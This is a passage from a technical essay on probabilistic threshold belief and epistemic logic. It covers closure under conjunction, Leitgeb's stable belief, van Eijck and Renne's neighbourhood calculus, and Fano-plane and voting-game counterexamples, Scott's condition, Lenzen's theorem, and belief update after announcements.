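People often reason from several premises. A spectator believes that her train leaves at nine, that the journey takes an hour and that the race starts at eleven, and concludes that she will be there in time. No single premise entails this conclusion. Monotonicity lets her draw conclusions from one belief together with things she knows, but it doesn't give her this conclusion if she merely believes all three premises. One may wonder what use beliefs are if she cannot combine them.

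A defender of threshold belief can answer that she may combine them, as long as she keeps track of the risk. The proof about complements also bounds that risk, since it shows that if each of n premises has a probability above t, their conjunction has a probability above 1 − n(1 − t). Three premises above 0.99 support a conclusion above 0.97, which is good enough for catching a race. For 300 such premises, the formula gives no guarantee. Makinson similarly rehabilitates conjunction in part, as a "lossy" rule. This seems to fit ordinary practice, since people rely on short arguments from several premises but become wary of very long ones.

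Closure also has the advantage that a person's beliefs form a single picture of the world. If they are closed and consistent, and her cell is finite, then C is that picture, and we can ask whether the world is as she takes it to be. The race agent has no such picture, because there is no world at which all her beliefs are true. A related worry is that we often show someone is wrong by pointing out that her beliefs cannot all be true. This criticism is much weaker if an author can reply that the same is true of every sensible person who has written a book.

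Someone who gives up closure must therefore explain which inconsistencies are harmless, and Makinson looks for criteria that decide when it is reasonable to keep an inconsistent set of beliefs. One natural criterion is the number of beliefs needed to produce the inconsistency. The author's beliefs are inconsistent only when all 301 are taken together, and the critic cannot say which of them to drop. Two beliefs that contradict each other are much more serious, and determinacy excludes such pairs.

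Both arguments are good reasons to think that some important attitude is closed under conjunction. Williamson's outright belief, the disposition to rely on something as a premise, is a plausible candidate. But the arguments don't show that thinking something likely, which is the attitude betting belief represents, is closed too. The race agent's probabilities do give her a single picture of the chances, but not of how the race will end.

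### Leitgeb's stable belief

Hannes Leitgeb has made the strongest attempt to keep both closure and a probability threshold, first in a paper of 2013 and then in *The Stability Theory of Belief* (2014). The idea is that a belief should have a high probability and should keep it when the agent supposes other things, provided that they are compatible with the belief. With a threshold of ½, a non-empty proposition X in the cell is stable when

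P_w(X | Y) > ½ for every Y ⊆ [w] such that X ∩ Y ≠ ∅

As *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) puts the rule, the agent believes whatever the logically strongest stable proposition entails. This gives her a consistent set of beliefs that is closed under conjunction. (The same paper separates the rule from Leitgeb's later "Humean Thesis on Belief", which does not try to reduce belief to probability.)

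Leitgeb proved that X is stable exactly when each world in X is more probable than all the worlds outside X put together, so we don't have to check every supposition. X is least probable under the supposition that leaves only the least probable world in X and every world outside X. If X is still more probable than not under that supposition, it is more probable than not under all the others.

The test also shows that a finite cell always has a strongest stable proposition. Suppose that X and Y are both stable and neither entails the other. Then some world x is in X but not Y, and some world y is in Y but not X. Since X is stable, x is more probable than y, and since Y is stable, y is more probable than x. This is impossible, so for any two stable propositions, one entails the other.

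Now take the race in which the chances are 3 : 2 : 1, so that the probabilities are ½, ⅓ and ⅙. {w₁} is not stable, because its probability is exactly ½ and not above it. The other single worlds are less probable still. {w₁, w₂} is stable, since ½ and ⅓ are both greater than ⅙. The agent therefore believes that horse 3 will lose, and nothing stronger. The belief passes as follows:

| Supposition | Compatible with "horse 3 loses"? | Probability that horse 3 loses |
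|---|---|---|
| none | yes | ⅚ |
| horse 1 loses | yes | ⅔ |
| horse 2 loses | yes | ¾ |
| horse 3 wins | no | 0 |

Someone with betting beliefs also believes that horse 2 will lose, which has a probability of ⅔. This belief is not stable, because its probability drops to ⅓ given that horse 1 loses.

The last row of the table does not count against the belief, because Leitgeb tests only suppositions that are compatible with it. In van Eijck's 2015 paraphrase, which omits this restriction, belief in φ is stable when φ is more probable than ¬φ given any consistent ψ. But ψ could then be ¬φ itself, and φ has probability 0 given ¬φ. Only propositions whose negation the agent has ruled out meet this condition, so stable belief amounts to certainty. Van Eijck's definition for neighbourhood models has the same defect, because it requires belief in φ to survive restriction to any non-empty part of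 the cell, including the part where φ is false.

When the three horses have equal chances, Leitgeb's own condition leads to the same result. {w₁, w₂} fails the test because ⅓ is not greater than ⅓, and {w₁} fails because ⅓ is not greater than ⅔. Only the whole cell is stable, so the agent believes nothing beyond what she knows. This holds for a fair lottery of any size, because if a proposition excludes even one ticket, each world inside it is no more probable than that ticket's world. Leitgeb's rule thus avoids the lottery paradox in the first way, since the agent does not believe of any ticket that it will lose.

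### When threshold beliefs are closed

Stable belief is closer to threshold belief than it looks. Threshold beliefs are always monotonic, so they are closed under deduction if they are closed under conjunction. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, work out when this holds. They count a proposition as believed when its probability is at least the threshold, rather than strictly above it. In finite models, this makes a difference only when the probability equals the threshold.

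Their answer uses the notion of a step. A probability measure has a step at a world if that world is more probable than all the less probable worlds combined, and there is at least one less probable world. Flaminio and colleagues prove that some threshold between ½ and 1 gives closed beliefs that go beyond certainty exactly when the measure has a step. In their example, four worlds have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05. There is a step at the first world, since 0.6 is greater than 0.4, and another at the second, since 0.3 is greater than 0.1. Each step yields its own set of closed beliefs:

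- With a threshold of 0.6, the agent believes whatever is true at the first world.
- With a threshold of 0.9, she believes whatever is true at both of the first two worlds.

The race with chances of 3 : 2 : 1 has one step, at w₂, because ⅓ is greater than ⅙. In terms of strict thresholds, its lists are:

| Threshold | List | Closed under conjunction? |
|---|---|---|
| from ½ to just below ⅔ | {w₁, w₂}, {w₁, w₃}, W | no |
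| from ⅔ to just below ⅚ | {w₁, w₂}, W | yes |
| from ⅚ to just below 1 | W | yes, but she believes only what she knows |

The middle row matches the agent's stable beliefs, and Flaminio, Godo and colleagues explain why in *Probabilistic Epistemic Spaces, Lockean Beliefs, Stable Beliefs and Change* (2026). If threshold beliefs are closed under conjunction, the strongest of them is stable in Leitgeb's sense for ½. Conversely, if X is stable for ½, then believing everything at least as probable as X gives closed beliefs, with X as the strongest. The converse follows from the simple test, because a proposition that omits a world of X loses more probability than all the worlds outside X could add, and so is less probable than X.

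The 2025 paper had called stability a stronger requirement than closure, because it used the same threshold for both. In the race, a threshold of ⅔ gives beliefs that are closed under conjunction, but {w₁, w₂} is not stable for ⅔, because its probability given that horse 1 loses is exactly ⅔.

Betting belief is closed under conjunction only if one world has a probability above ½ or two worlds have exactly ½ each, a result that Flaminio and colleagues attribute to Didier Dubois and Henri Prade. To prove this, suppose that betting beliefs are closed, and let C be the strongest of them. If a world is in C, the agent does not believe that the world is not actual, so its probability is at least ½. At most two worlds can be that probable. If C contains two, they are the only worlds in the cell, and she believes only what she knows. If C contains only one, its probability must be above ½ because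 she believes C.

### The price of stability

Closure under conjunction becomes more demanding as an agent's beliefs leave more possibilities open. Flaminio and colleagues prove that if her strongest belief goes beyond what she knows and contains n worlds, its probability must be above n/(n + 1). This is because each of the n worlds has to be more probable than all the excluded worlds together, so the excluded worlds must have a total probability below 1/(n + 1). The threshold is ⅔ for two worlds and about 99.9% for 1,000.

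The history book example shows how severe this can be. Suppose again that the author's 300 claims are independent, each with a probability of 0.99, and let each world settle which of them are true. A world with m true claims is 99 times as probable as a world with m − 1. But when m is between 2 and 300, there are at least 300 worlds with m − 1 true claims, and together they are more than three times as probable as any one world with m. So there is no step at any world with two or more true claims. The only step is at the worlds with one true claim, because the only less probable world is the one where all her claims are false. On Leitgeb's rule, she therefore believes that at least one of her claims is true, but she does not believe any particular claim.

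Stable beliefs are also sensitive to small differences in probability. In a lottery with 1,000 equally likely tickets, the agent has no belief about any ticket. If ticket 1,000 is very slightly less likely to win than the others, which remain equally likely, she believes that it will lose. She still has no belief about ticket 999, although its chances are almost the same.

Adding an irrelevant detail can have a similar effect. In the 3 : 2 : 1 race, the agent believes that horse 3 will lose. If the worlds also specify how an unrelated fair coin lands, there are six of them, with probabilities of ¼, ¼, ⅙, ⅙, 1/12 and 1/12. The agent's belief is then no longer stable, because the world where horse 2 wins and the coin lands heads has a probability of ⅙, which is not greater than the probability that horse 3 wins, also ⅙. No stronger proposition is stable either, and neither is any weaker one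 except the whole cell, so she loses every belief that goes beyond what she knows. Threshold beliefs about the race do not change, because the coin does not affect any horse's chances.

A defender of stable belief can reply that what someone believes depends on the question she is considering, and that a question about the race does not involve the coin. This is plausible, and it helps the author too. If she considers only whether her first claim is true, there are two possibilities, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the claim is stable. She can believe each of her 300 claims, one question at a time. But closure then holds only among answers to the same question, so she still cannot conjoin her 300 beliefs.

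## When beliefs can be given a probability

A probability measure and a threshold always determine a list of beliefs. It is harder to tell whether some probability measure produces a given list. Van Eijck and Renne say that a measure agrees with a model for threshold t if every world has positive probability and, at each world w, the agent believes exactly those propositions X within her cell for which P_w(X) > t.

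Monotonicity, no-inconsistency and determinacy do not guarantee an agreeing measure for t = ½. Suppose an agent cannot rule out a win by any of three horses, and believes only that one of them will win. Her list is {W}, which satisfies all three conditions. She believes neither that horse 1 will win nor that it will lose, so neither proposition can have a probability above ½, and both must have exactly ½. The same holds for horses 2 and 3, so the three worlds would have a total probability of 1½ rather than 1.

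### Strong commitment

Betting belief satisfies a further condition, strong commitment, which excludes this agent:

(sc) If [w] − X ∉ N(w) and X ⊊ Y ⊆ [w], then Y ∈ N(w).

The notation X ⊊ Y means that Y contains every world in X and at least one more. To see that betting belief satisfies (sc), suppose the agent does not believe the complement of X.

1. The complement has a probability of at most ½, so X has a probability of at least ½.
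2. Y contains another world, which has positive probability.
3. So Y has a probability above ½, and she believes it.

If the agent is undecided about X because the chances are exactly even, then adding any further possibility to X gives a proposition the agent believes. For example, banker i has no view on whether firm a will win, but believes that a or b will.

Determinacy and (sc) together imply monotonicity. Suppose X is on the list and X ⊆ Y ⊆ [w]. If Y = X, then Y is on the list by assumption. If Y is strictly weaker than X, then the complement of X is not on the list, by determinacy, so Y is on the list, by (sc).

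Of the 11 lists for a three-world cell that satisfy the earlier conditions, seven also satisfy (sc), and each of these has an agreeing probability for ½:

| The agent believes whatever is true at | Number of lists | Suitable probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| one particular world | 3 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| one particular world and at least one other | 3 | ½, ¼, ¼ |
| any two or more worlds | 1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |

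Strong commitment can fail for thresholds above ½. Van Eijck gives a counterexample for any such threshold. For t = 0.6, let w₁, w₂ and w₃ have probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The complement of {w₁} has a probability of exactly 0.6, which is not above the threshold, so the agent does not believe it. By (sc) she would then have to believe {w₁, w₂}, but its probability is only 0.5. The principle fails because, when the agent does not believe the complement of X, X is only guaranteed a probability of at least 0.4, and adding one more world may not raise that above 0.6.

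### The 2016 calculus

Van Eijck and Renne's calculus of 2016 combines the S5 principles for knowledge with six axioms for belief. Each belief axiom matches a condition on the list:

| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| B⊤ | (n) |
| Bφ → KBφ | (a) |
| ¬Bφ → K¬Bφ | (a) |
| K(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ) | (m) |
| Bφ → ¬B¬φ | (d) |
| (¬B¬φ ∧ ¬K¬(¬φ ∧ ψ)) → B(φ ∨ ψ) | (sc) |

The second conjunct of the last axiom means that, for all the agent knows, ψ is true and φ is false. This makes φ ∨ ψ strictly weaker than φ within her cell, so if she does not believe ¬φ, she must believe φ ∨ ψ. Condition (c) has no axiom of its own because the rule for belief sentences already takes it into account.

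Although condition (m) follows from (d) and (sc), its axiom does not follow from the other axioms. A counterexample has a single world and an agent who believes every true sentence except the basic sentence p, which is also true. She satisfies all the other axioms but violates the monotonicity axiom, because she knows ⊤ → p and believes ⊤ but does not believe p. No neighbourhood list could represent her, because p and ⊤ are true at exactly the same worlds. The monotonicity axiom ensures that an agent who knows two sentences are equivalent believes both or neither.

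The calculus is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true in all epistemic neighbourhood models of the 2016 kind. Van Eijck and Renne also state that it is complete, so that it proves everything true in all these models. Their proof starts from a sentence φ that the calculus does not prove and builds a model where φ is false:

1. Collect ¬φ, ⊤, all their parts, and the negations of these. This gives a finite stock of sentences.
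2. Let the worlds be the largest consistent subsets of the stock.
3. Put two worlds in the same cell if the same sentences of the forms Kψ and KBψ follow from both, for ψ in the stock.
4. Whenever Bψ follows from w, for some ψ in the stock, add to N(w) the set of worlds in the cell that contain ψ.
5. Show that each sentence in the stock is true at exactly the worlds that contain it. Since φ is not provable, ¬φ is consistent and belongs to some world, where φ is false.

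### Sets that no sentence defines

Step 4 lists only sets defined by a sentence in the stock, but (m) and (sc) apply to every set of worlds in the cell. Van Eijck and Renne check (m) only for pairs of sets defined this way, and their check of (sc) is similarly limited.

Applying the construction to the sentence Bp ∧ q, whose stock includes p and q but not p ∨ q, shows that the gap is real. One cell contains four worlds, which agree on Bp and differ over p and q. The agent's list there contains only two sets, the two worlds where p is true and the whole cell. Monotonicity also requires the set of three worlds where p or q is true, so the construction has not produced an epistemic neighbourhood model.

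Van Eijck and Renne's 2014 paper avoids this problem for a single agent by using a larger stock of sentences. The stock contains all combinations of the original sentences by "not", "and" and "or", and the results of putting K or B in front of any of these. Two worlds in the same cell can then differ only in sentences that are not about what the agent knows or believes. Each world in the cell has a conjunction of such sentences that picks it out, and a disjunction of these conjunctions picks out any set of worlds in the cell. Every set involved in (m) or (sc) therefore has a sentence to which the axioms apply. The method fails with several agents, because two worlds in one agent's cell may differ in what another agent believes. The 2014 paper leaves this case to future work, specifically because of (sc).

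The 2016 theorem covers several agents, and it is true despite the gap. One way to repair the proof is to use all the sentences of the language, so that the worlds are the largest consistent sets of sentences. There are infinitely many of them, which the 2016 definition allows. The list for each cell then takes three steps:

1. If a sentence defines X within the cell, put X on the list exactly when the agent believes that sentence. By the axioms, (m), (d) and (sc) hold among these definable sets. Call a definable set tied if the agent believes neither it nor its complement.
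2. Add every set that contains a listed set or strictly contains a tied one. It follows from step 1 that any two sets now on the list overlap.
3. For each remaining pair of complements, other than the tied pairs, add exactly one member, and do so in such a way that any two sets on the list still overlap. Zorn's lemma, a standard principle of set theory, guarantees that this is possible.

The finished list satisfies all the conditions for every set of worlds. The added sets do not change what the agent believes, because no sentence expresses any of them.

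### Seven worlds without a probability

(d) and (sc) guarantee an agreeing probability for ½ when there are three worlds, but not when there are seven. Van Eijck and Renne adapt a counterexample from Peter Walley and Terrence Fine (1979), and in 2016 they describe it using the Fano plane, a geometry with seven points and seven lines. Each line contains three points, any two points lie on exactly one line, and any two lines meet in a point.

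Let the points a to g be the worlds of a single cell. At each of them, the agent believes X exactly when X contains all three points of some line.

| Line | Complement |
|---|---|
| abc | defg |
| cde | abfg |
| aef | bcdg |
| adg | bcef |
| cfg | abde |
| beg | acdf |
| bdf | aceg |

Her list is monotonic because if a set contains a line, so does any set that includes it. It satisfies determinacy because any two lines meet, so a set and its complement cannot both contain a line.

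We can prove (sc) by counting the sets in the list. It contains the seven lines, 28 of the 35 four-point sets (each a line plus one other point) and all 29 larger sets. That makes 64, exactly half of the 128 subsets. By determinacy, the list contains at most one member of each of the 64 complementary pairs, so with 64 members it contains exactly one from each pair. The agent is therefore opinionated. If she does not believe the complement of X, she believes X and, by monotonicity, everything weaker, so (sc) holds.

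Now suppose that some probability measure agrees with her list for ½.

1. She believes every line, so each line is more probable than its complement.
2. The seven lines together are therefore more probable, in total, than the seven complements.
3. Each point lies on three lines, so the probabilities of the lines add up to 3.
4. Each point lies in four complements, so their probabilities add up to 4. This contradicts step 2.

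No other threshold t works, because each line would need a probability above t, which requires 7t < 3, while each complement would need a probability of at most t, which requires 7t ≥ 4.

The agent would also lose money by betting on her beliefs. If she stakes $1 to collect $2 on each of the seven lines, she pays $7. Exactly three of the bets win whichever world is actual, so she collects $6. She is in a position to know that four of these seven beliefs are false. By contrast, the agent in the three-horse race makes a sure profit if she bets at the same odds on each of her three beliefs that a particular horse will lose.

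### Six worlds are enough

Van Eijck conjectured in 2015 that seven worlds are the minimum for a counterexample, but added that this "needs to be checked". The conjecture is false. Take a cell with worlds 0 to 5, and let the agent's list at each of them contain every set of four or more worlds and the following ten triples:

012, 013, 024, 035, 045, 125, 134, 145, 234, 235

There are twenty triples in all, which form ten complementary pairs, and the list contains one from each pair:

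| Believed | Complement | Believed | Complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 012 | 345 | 125 | 034 |
| 013 | 245 | 134 | 025 |
| 024 | 135 | 145 | 023 |
| 035 | 124 | 234 | 015 |
| 045 | 123 | 235 | 014 |

The list satisfies (c), (n) and (a), since all the worlds are in one cell and share the same list, which includes the whole cell. Any set larger than a triple has at least four worlds, so the list is monotonic. The complement of a set with four or more worlds has at most two worlds and is not on the list, so determinacy holds. The agent is again opinionated, which gives (sc).

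Each world belongs to five of the ten believed triples and to five of their complements. Under any probability measure, the probabilities of the believed triples therefore sum to 5, and so do those of their complements. No measure can agree with the list for the threshold ½, because each believed triple would then be more probable than its complement, and the first sum would be greater than the second.

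Four of her beliefs, 012, 035, 145 and 234, are enough for the contradiction. Every world belongs to exactly two of them, so their probabilities add up to 2 and cannot all be above ½. If she bets on all four at even odds, she only gets her stakes back. If she pays $1.01 for each chance to collect $2, because she regards each bet as favourable, she loses four cents whatever happens.

Six worlds are the minimum. If a list on a five-world cell satisfies (d) and (sc), and there is a single world whose complement the agent does not believe, then by (sc) she believes everything strictly weaker than that world. Giving that world a probability of ½, or slightly more if she believes it outright, produces her list.

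Otherwise she believes every set of four worlds, and we only have to check how she judges pairs against triples. Call a pair strong if she does not believe the complementary triple. If a pair is strong, then by (sc) she believes the complement of any pair disjoint from it, so no two strong pairs are disjoint. The strong pairs therefore either all share a world or are the three pairs formed from three worlds. Suitable probabilities are easy to find in each case. For example, if she believes 01, 02 and 12, we can give worlds 0, 1 and 2 a probability of 0.3 each and the other two 0.05 each. The argument for smaller cells is simpler.

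### Voting games

The six-world example was available in voting theory, in different terms, long before 2015. A simple game consists of a set of players and a list of winning coalitions, where adding players to a winning coalition never makes it lose. If we read players as worlds and winning coalitions as believed propositions, a simple game is a monotonic list. A game is weighted if we can give each player a number of votes so that a coalition wins exactly when its votes reach a fixed quota. The votes correspond to probabilities and the quota to the threshold.

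Gvozdeva and Slinko (2009), in *Weighted and Roughly Weighted Simple Games*, give the UN Security Council as an example. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen members, including all five permanent ones. This is equivalent to giving each permanent member 7 votes and each of the others 1, with a quota of 39 out of 45. If we treat each member's share of the votes as a probability, and each winning coalition as a believed proposition, the agent would believe exactly the propositions with probability above about 0.85.

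In a constant-sum game, either a coalition or its complement wins, but never both. These games correspond to agents who are monotonic, determinate and opinionated, like those in the two counterexamples. Gvozdeva and Slinko credit John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern with showing, in their book on game theory, that every constant-sum game with fewer than six players has weights, but some with six players do not. Gvozdeva and Slinko's own six-player example uses the winning triples 124, 136, 235, 145, 256 and 346. Each player belongs to three of these six triples, so again the triples cannot all outweigh their complements. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's book also contains the game based on the Fano plane.

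Van Eijck's conjecture is still correct for opinionated agents if we allow an agent to believe some propositions with a probability of exactly ½. This follows from a result about roughly weighted games, in which coalitions above the quota win, those below it lose, and those exactly at the quota may do either. The six-world example is roughly weighted because we can give every world one vote and set the quota at three. All twenty triples then meet the quota exactly, so the list may include some and omit others. The seven-player Fano game has no rough weights, and Gvozdeva and Slinko prove that it is the smallest constant-sum game without them.

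Alan Taylor and William Zwicker found a general test for whether a game is weighted. If some winning coalitions can exchange players among themselves and all become losing coalitions, the game is not weighted, because the exchange would leave their total number of votes unchanged. Taylor and Zwicker also proved the converse, that a game is weighted if no such exchange exists. In the six-world example, 012 and 035 can exchange worlds 1 and 3 to become 023 and 015, neither of which the agent believes. In the Fano plane, the lines abc and cde can exchange b and d to become acd and bce, neither of which is a line.

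For belief, the test determines whether some measure and threshold produce a given monotonic list. If the list satisfies determinacy, the threshold can always be at least ½, because each believed proposition is then more probable than its complement. The test is finite for a finite cell. Gvozdeva and Slinko show that with n players, checking trades among up to (n + 1)·n^(n/2) coalitions is enough, or 1,512 for six players. According to *Trading Transforms of Non-weighted Simple Games and Integer Weights* (2021), any weighted game can be represented with whole numbers of votes, so an agent's probabilities can always be fractions.

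### Scott's condition

The corresponding problem for comparative probability is older. Bruno de Finetti proposed five requirements for the relation "at least as probable as" between propositions, and conjectured that any relation meeting them comes from a probability measure. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg refuted the conjecture in 1959 with an example that has only five outcomes.

Van Eijck and Renne give a version in which outcomes p, q, r, s and t have weights 4, 1, 3, 2 and 6. They rank all propositions by weight, except that {p, q, r} counts as strictly more probable than {s, t}, although both weigh 8. No other set weighs 8, so this exception leaves the rest of the ranking intact, and de Finetti's requirements still hold. But the ranking makes p equal to {q, r}, {r, s} equal to {p, q}, and {q, t} equal to {p, r}. If a probability measure satisfies these three equations, adding them shows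 that it makes {s, t} and {p, q, r} equally probable, so no probability measure agrees with the whole ranking.

Kraft and his colleagues found what was missing, and Dana Scott restated it in terms of linear algebra in 1964. The version for belief is:

(scott) Let X₁, …, Xₘ and Y₁, …, Yₘ be subsets of [w] such that every world belongs to at least as many of the Y's as of the X's. If X₁ ∈ N(w), and [w] − Xᵢ ∉ N(w) for i = 2, …, m, then at least one of the Y's is in N(w).

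Betting belief satisfies the condition for every m:

1. The agent believes X₁, so its probability is above ½. She does not believe the complements of the other X's, so each of these has a probability of at least ½. The total is above m/2.
2. Every world contributes its probability to at least as many Y's as X's, so the probabilities of the Y's also add up to more than m/2.
3. There are m Y's, so at least one of them has a probability above ½.

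For m = 1 the condition is monotonicity. The case m = 2 already excludes both counterexamples. In the six-world model, let the X's be 012 and 035 and the Y's be 023 and 015. Each world belongs to as many X's as Y's, but the agent believes both X's and neither of the Y's. The same holds for the Fano plane if the X's are the lines abc and cde and the Y's are the sets acd and bce.

Given determinacy, the condition has an equivalent, more intuitive version. Suppose a finite list of propositions, possibly with repetitions, contains at least one that the agent believes and none whose complement she believes. Then at some world in her cell, more than half of the entries in the list are true.

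- To derive this from (scott), suppose that at most half of the X's are true at every world. Then at least as many complements as X's are true at every world, so by (scott) she believes one of the complements. But determinacy excludes the complement of X₁, and she does not believe the others by assumption.
- For the converse, suppose that the X's and Y's violate (scott). Make a list of the X's and the complements of the Y's. No more than half of these 2m propositions are true at any world.

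An agent with betting beliefs may therefore know that some of her beliefs are false, but she cannot know, of any list of them, that at least half are false. The author of the history book meets this condition, since at most one of her 301 beliefs needs to be false, but the agent with the Fano plane does not.

The condition can also be an axiom in the language of K and B:

[(φ₁, …, φₘ 𝕀 ψ₁, …, ψₘ) ∧ Bφ₁ ∧ ¬B¬φ₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬B¬φₘ] → (Bψ₁ ∨ … ∨ Bψₘ)

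The expression in round brackets, which Krister Segerberg devised, means that the agent knows that at least as many ψ's as φ's are true. It abbreviates an ordinary sentence that lists every permissible combination of truth and falsity. For m = 2, there are 11 such combinations out of 16. For m = 7, which is needed to mention all seven Fano lines at once, there are 9,908 out of 16,384. Van Eijck and Renne speak of a "formidable coding cost".

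The calculus needs a separate axiom for each m. In voting theory, Gvozdeva and Slinko show that for some games with n players, the shortest trade that proves the game has no weights involves at least about n/2 winning coalitions, so no fixed number of coalitions is enough for games of every size.

### Lenzen's theorem

Wolfgang Lenzen proved in 1980 that nothing else is missing for the threshold ½. In van Eijck and Renne's version, every finite epistemic neighbourhood model that satisfies (d), (sc) and (scott) has an agreeing probability measure for ½. The proof deals with each cell separately and looks for suitable weights:

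1. Write each proposition as a row of numbers, with 1 for each world in it and 0 for each world outside it. The weight of a proposition is the sum of the weights of its worlds.
2. If the agent does not believe the complement of X, then X must weigh at least as much as its complement. If she also believes X, it must weigh more.
3. Each world must have a positive weight.
4. By a theorem of Scott's, such a finite system of inequalities has a solution unless some of them, possibly with repetitions, add up to a contradiction.
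5. With (d), Scott's condition prevents the inequalities in step 2 from contradicting each other. Strong commitment prevents a conflict with step 3.
6. Divide the weights by their total to obtain probabilities within the cell. To get a measure on the whole model, give each cell an equal share of the total probability.

None of the three conditions is redundant. Thresholds below ½ satisfy (scott) but can violate (d). The list {{w₁, w₂}, W} satisfies (d) and (scott) but violates (sc). It satisfies the first two because it contains exactly the propositions with a probability above ½ when w₁ and w₂ have probability ½ each and w₃ has probability 0. It violates (sc) because the agent believes neither {w₂, w₃} nor {w₁, w₃}. No measure that gives every world a positive probability produces this list for the threshold ½, because w₁ and w₂ would each need at least ½, which leaves nothing for w₃.

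The theorem also implies that the single-agent calculus with the Scott axioms proves exactly the sentences that are true in every finite probability model when B means "has a probability above ½". Without these axioms, the calculus is incomplete for this interpretation. A sentence can describe the Fano model by listing what the agent believes and does not believe. The negation of this sentence is true in all probability models, but the calculus does not prove it because it is false in the Fano model.

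### Other thresholds

The 2014 paper leaves open which conditions are needed for thresholds above ½, where (sc) and (scott) can both fail. Van Eijck and Renne suggest replacements. One of these holds for every threshold. It keeps the counting requirement of Scott's condition but assumes that the agent believes all the X's.

Van Eijck and Renne's other suggestions generalise (sc) in a way that depends on t. If the agent does not believe the complement of X, then X has probability at least 1 − t. For t = 0.6, two disjoint propositions of this kind have a combined probability of at least 0.8, so she must believe their disjunction. For t = ⅔, the combined probability may be exactly ⅔, so she need only believe something strictly weaker than the disjunction. They did not show that conditions of this sort are enough, and suspected that Scott's condition would also need a version for each threshold.

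Rothschild (2021) later came close to an answer. *Lockean Beliefs, Dutch Books, and Scoring Systems* characterises the sets of beliefs that fit a threshold t, first by the bets they support and then by their accuracy. Rooyakkers (2025) sets out the betting version in *Dutch Strategies, Accuracy-Dominance, Lockean Beliefs, and their Plannings*. An agent who believes X is willing to buy, for t dollars, a ticket that pays $1 if X is true, and an agent who does not believe X is willing to sell the ticket at that price. Rothschild proves that no combination of these trades guarantees the agent a loss if and only if some probability measure assigns at least t to everything she believes and at most t to everything else.

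This leaves open whether an agent believes a proposition whose probability is exactly t. The agent with six worlds passes Rothschild's test for t = ½, because equal probabilities give all twenty triples exactly ½, but no measure agrees with her list in van Eijck and Renne's stricter sense. Rothschild's test also allows worlds with probability zero.

The standard theory of linear inequalities supplies an exact condition for models with finitely many worlds. A list has an agreeing measure for t exactly when both of the following hold within each cell:

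- Any combination of tickets that includes at least one purchase makes a profit at some world.
- Any combination that consists only of sales either makes a profit at some world or breaks even at every world.

Both rules are necessary for an agreeing measure to exist. If a measure agrees with the list, each purchase has a positive expected gain and no sale has an expected loss. A combination that includes a purchase therefore has a positive expected gain, so it makes a profit at some world. A combination of sales alone has an expected gain of at least zero, and since every world has positive probability, it cannot make a loss at one world without making a profit at another. The two rules are also sufficient, by the same kind of argument as Lenzen's theorem. If no measure agrees with the list, some of the inequalities that such a measure would have to satisfy add up to a contradiction, and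 these inequalities describe a combination of tickets that breaks one of the rules.

All the conditions that van Eijck and Renne suggested are special cases. For example, suppose that t = 0.6, that X₁ and X₂ are disjoint propositions, and that the agent does not believe the complement of X₁, the complement of X₂, or the disjunction of X₁ and X₂. She is willing to sell tickets on all three for a total of $1.80. At every world, exactly two of the tickets pay out $1 each, so she loses 20 cents.

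For a rational threshold and a single agent, turning the exact condition into axioms looks routine. Each instance only compares how many propositions are true on two finite lists, which Segerberg's method can express, and the 2014 completeness proof already provides a sentence for every set of worlds. The set of axioms would be infinite and unwieldy, as it is for the threshold ½, but this does not rule out a simpler one.

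Logics whose formulas include numerical thresholds avoid the problem. *A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic* (Wang 2026), for example, has a separate operator for every rational threshold, so its formulas can express that an agent gives φ a probability of at least 0.6 and ψ at least 0.3. The 2014 question, by contrast, concerns what one can prove with a single belief operator whose threshold does not appear in the language.

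## What happens when the agent learns something

All the models so far describe an agent whose information stays the same. The simplest way to add learning is the public announcement, in which all agents learn together that a sentence φ is true. Jan Plaza's rule is to delete every world where φ is false, so an agent's knowledge cell [w] becomes [w] ∩ ⟦φ⟧. An agent who knows only that one of three horses won has the cell {w₁, w₂, w₃}. An announcement that horse 3 lost deletes w₃, and her cell becomes {w₁, w₂}.

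Probabilities are easier to update by this rule than neighbourhoods are. Dividing the weight of each remaining world by the new total makes the weights add up to 1 again. Every proposition then has the probability it previously had conditional on φ. As van Eijck observes, deleting worlds therefore agrees with Bayesian conditioning, the standard account of learning in probability theory.

### Cutting the neighbourhoods down

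A natural rule is to remove the deleted worlds from each neighbourhood, which turns X into X ∩ ⟦φ⟧. Van Eijck and Li show that this fails for Alice, who believes that her ticket t will win a lottery with 10,000 tickets. Her list contains every set of worlds that includes t:

N(w) = {X : t ∈ X}

She now learns that another ticket, v, has won. Only the world v remains, and each neighbourhood shrinks to its intersection with {v}. For example, {t} becomes ∅, and {t, v} becomes {v}. Her new list is {∅, {v}}.

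This list violates no-inconsistency, because Alice now believes a contradiction. It also violates determinacy, because it contains both ∅ and {v}, which are complements in her new cell. The list is still monotonic, as the 2023 paper *Fitchean Ignorance and First-order Ignorance* states in general: cutting a monotonic list down to a non-empty set of worlds always leaves it monotonic. Since Alice's list is monotonic and contains ∅, it contains every set of worlds in her new cell.

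The rule goes wrong because it confuses two kinds of conditional belief. If the list is monotonic and ψ is not about belief or knowledge, an agent who follows the rule believes ψ after learning φ exactly when she believed φ → ψ beforehand:

- Suppose that cutting some neighbourhood X leaves the worlds in her cell where φ and ψ are both true. Then φ → ψ is true throughout X, so by monotonicity she already believed it.
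- Suppose she already believed φ → ψ. Cutting the corresponding neighbourhood leaves exactly the worlds where φ and ψ are both true.

Alice believes that v will lose, so she believes "v wins → ψ" for every ψ. When she learns that v won, the rule makes her believe every ψ.

*Conditional Beliefs* (Girlando, Negri and colleagues) adapts an example from Stalnaker that separates the two kinds. Someone believes that Jones is a coward, but would stop believing it on learning that Jones had been sent into battle, since only brave men are sent. "Jones has been sent into battle → Jones is a coward" follows from "Jones is a coward", so by monotonicity this person believes the implication. But the implication does not describe what they would believe if they learned that Jones had been sent.

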